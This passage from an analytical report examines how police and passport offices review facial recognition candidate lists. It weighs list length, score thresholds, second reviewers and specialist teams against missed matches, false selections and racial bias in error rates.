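| 10 | 34 seconds | 34% | 52 seconds |
| 50 | 87 seconds | 87% | 11 minutes |
| 75 | 120 seconds | Over 100% | Keeps growing |

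Lengthening the list from 10 faces to 50 makes each review two and a half times as long and the wait for an answer 13 times as long. With 75 faces, the reviewer clears 30 lists an hour while 36 arrive, so 42 lists are waiting after a seven-hour shift. Clearing them would take almost an hour and a half. To keep up, the reviewer would have to cut the time per face from 2 seconds to 1.6, and would probably recognise fewer mates.

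The reviewer could instead read ten faces and, if none matches, read the same ten again. This takes about 47 seconds a list, just over half the time a list of 50 takes. It finds more mates than one reading of 50 as long as the second reading recovers at least 4% of the mates overlooked in the first.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares several ways of organising the work, using the 2010 results and a 70% chance of recognition. Second looks recover 39% of overlooked mates, as in the example with easy and hard faces.

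| Method | Faces read in a non-mated search | Mates found per 1,000 mated searches |
|---|---|---|
| 200 candidates, read once | 200 | 683 |
| 50 candidates, read once | 50 | 679 |
| 10 candidates, read once | 10 | 667 |
| 10 candidates, read by someone selected for skill | 10 | 701 |
| 10 candidates, read twice | 20 | 778 |
| Score threshold, read once | 0.5 | 623 |
| Score threshold, read twice | 1 | 726 |

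The score threshold in the table lets through one wrong candidate for every two non-mated searches. It removes some mates, but it leaves so few faces that reviewers could look at each one twice and still find more people than with a list of 50.

Modern software makes thresholds more attractive. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the Cognitec software used with the British police database. The tests used good photographs and a gallery of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, 3,510 of 3,513 mates ranked first and two ranked second. The software could not process the remaining photograph, so ranks 3 to 200 contained no mates.

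| Threshold | Mated searches that returned the mate | Non-mated searches that returned anybody |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

In an office with 10,000 searches and 25 mates, a threshold of 0.80 would cut the number of lists to review from 10,000 to about 300 and miss a mate about once in 40,000 searches. These figures are too optimistic for the police database, which holds around 19 million images and so has many more strangers who could pass the threshold. Old or blurred photographs would also lower the hit rate.

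Error rates also differed by race. At a threshold of 0.80, non-mated searches returned a candidate for 5.5% of Black subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 0.04% of White subjects. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed these false positives, but the software then found only 87% of Black subjects' mates, compared with 91% for White and 98% for Asian subjects.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs ordered a higher threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month. Many of the missing potential matches must have been strangers, so to judge the change, the police would have needed to know how many were correct, not just how many were lost.

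The stopping rule favours a short list for a routine search with a good portrait, and a longer one for a poor photograph or a serious crime. British police can already vary the length, since the National Physical Laboratory says that the number of candidates depends on the case. But detectives may treat every case as one that needs a longer list. An office could set the default at ten faces and ask for a reason to go further, which would also leave a record of how often the extra faces included the right person.

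The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on which lists that person sees. Suppose each reviewer selects the mate on 70% of mated lists and a stranger on 20% of non-mated lists, and their errors are independent.

| Lists the second reviewer sees | Mates referred | Non-mated lists with a false selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% |
| Selections only, and both must agree | 49% | at most 4% |
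| "No match" answers only | 91% | 36% |

Checking only selections protects innocent people but loses some of the mates that the first reviewer found. Checking the "no match" answers instead recovers mates, but it produces many more false selections and requires a second review of most lists. In practice, the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, so the real differences would be smaller. An office that wants both benefits could send "no match" lists to a second reviewer and then have a specialist check every selection.

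**Specialist teams.** Balsdon and colleagues tested whether choosing and combining reviewers improves on this. 114 students reviewed 80 passport lists, took two standard face tests and completed a questionnaire about their own ability. A week later, they reviewed another 80 lists. Each list had four candidates, and half the lists contained the applicant's earlier photograph, taken almost ten years before on average. Students rated each candidate from "certain nonmatch" to "certain match" and could revise their ratings before moving on.

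Selecting high scorers helped less than expected. Students who had scored at least one standard deviation above average in the first week were right on 78% of lists in the second, compared with 71% for everybody. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms (13%, compared with 21% for everybody), while their hit rate was only 3.6 points higher. Recruiting this way should therefore do more to spare innocent people than to find extra fraudsters. The best predictor of a student's score was their score on the same list task a week earlier (a correlation of 0.60), ahead of the Glasgow pair test (0.46), so a recruitment test should resemble the job.

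Averaging several people's ratings worked better. Balsdon and colleagues found that AUC rose from 0.87 for one student to 0.94 for three, and to 0.96 when all three were high scorers. Groups larger than about eight did little better. The students worked separately, which matters because a reviewer who sees a colleague's answer may just adopt it.

Some teams did consistently better than expected from their members' individual scores, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers measured sensitivity (d′) instead. The advantage probably arose because a strict member and a lenient one balance each other. Three people who read ten faces each do less work in total than one person who reads 50, although the office has to spend the fixed time for each list three times.

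If h falls as reviewers read more faces, shorter lists and shorter sessions both help. Five-minute breaks did not stop the decline in pair matching, so an office would do better to move reviewers to different work than to return them to the same queue after a break. This requires more trained people for the same number of lists. An option that needs fewer extra staff is to have reviewers who are starting a session recheck "no match" answers from the end of someone else's.

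Better photographs help both the algorithm and the reviewer. NIST recommends keeping high-resolution photographs for people to examine, including side views that show the ear, even if the software works from smaller copies.

Searching more of the photographs an agency already has can reduce misses more than lengthening the candidate list. When NIST gave the NEC-2 algorithm every past photograph of each person instead of only the latest, its rank-1 miss rate fell from 0.31% to 0.14%, a bigger improvement than reviewing 50 candidates gave. Most of that improvement came from people whose latest record was unusable. On cleaned data, the extra photographs reduced the miss rate only from 0.13% to 0.12%. An agency with bad records in its database would get some of the larger benefit.

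An operator can also correct a search before reading further down the list. In its tests, the National Physical Laboratory checked 28 photographs with odd results. In some, the software hadn't found the eyes or had picked up a small face in the background. An operator can mark the eyes by hand and search again, which takes less time than reading a long list of people who don't match.

### When a missed person is very costly

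Long lists make most sense when finding someone could save lives and there are only a few searches to review. Suppose finding a man who is planning an attack is worth $1 million, and a reviewer has selected nobody in the first 50 faces. Checking the next 150 takes five minutes, costs $3 and, based on the 2010 figures, has a 0.27% chance of finding him. That chance is worth about $2,600.

Even here, the reviewer should look at the top of the list again before reading on, or give it to somebody else while reading on. A poor photograph strengthens the case for both rechecking the top and reading further. With press and amateur photographs, one algorithm failed to rank 9% of mates first. If a list of 50 recovers half of those, and reviewers recognise half of the mates they see, then after a reviewer rejects the first face there is about a 3% chance that the mate is at ranks 2 to 50. That is worth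 pursuing in a murder inquiry, but there is about a 30% chance that the reviewer has already overlooked the mate at rank 1.

The cost of false selections can still outweigh the benefit of a longer list. If the reviewer wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000, reading ranks 51 to 200 leads to a false selection in 14% of these searches. The extra reading is worthwhile only if a false selection costs less than about $19,000 on average. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 after his arrest, so the longer list would do more harm than good if more than about one false selection in 16 led to an arrest like his. Police who want long lists in emergencies therefore need a quick way to rule people out before anyone acts on a selection, such as checking whether a candidate was in prison at the time.

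Some forces plan for such exceptions. PoliticsHome quotes Suffolk Police as saying they might lower the threshold on live face recognition cameras immediately after a terrorist attack to locate the suspects. A lower threshold produces more possible matches, as a longer list does, but the decision would apply to one emergency. If British police read 150 extra faces for each of their 25,000 monthly searches, the extra work would take about 2,100 hours a month.
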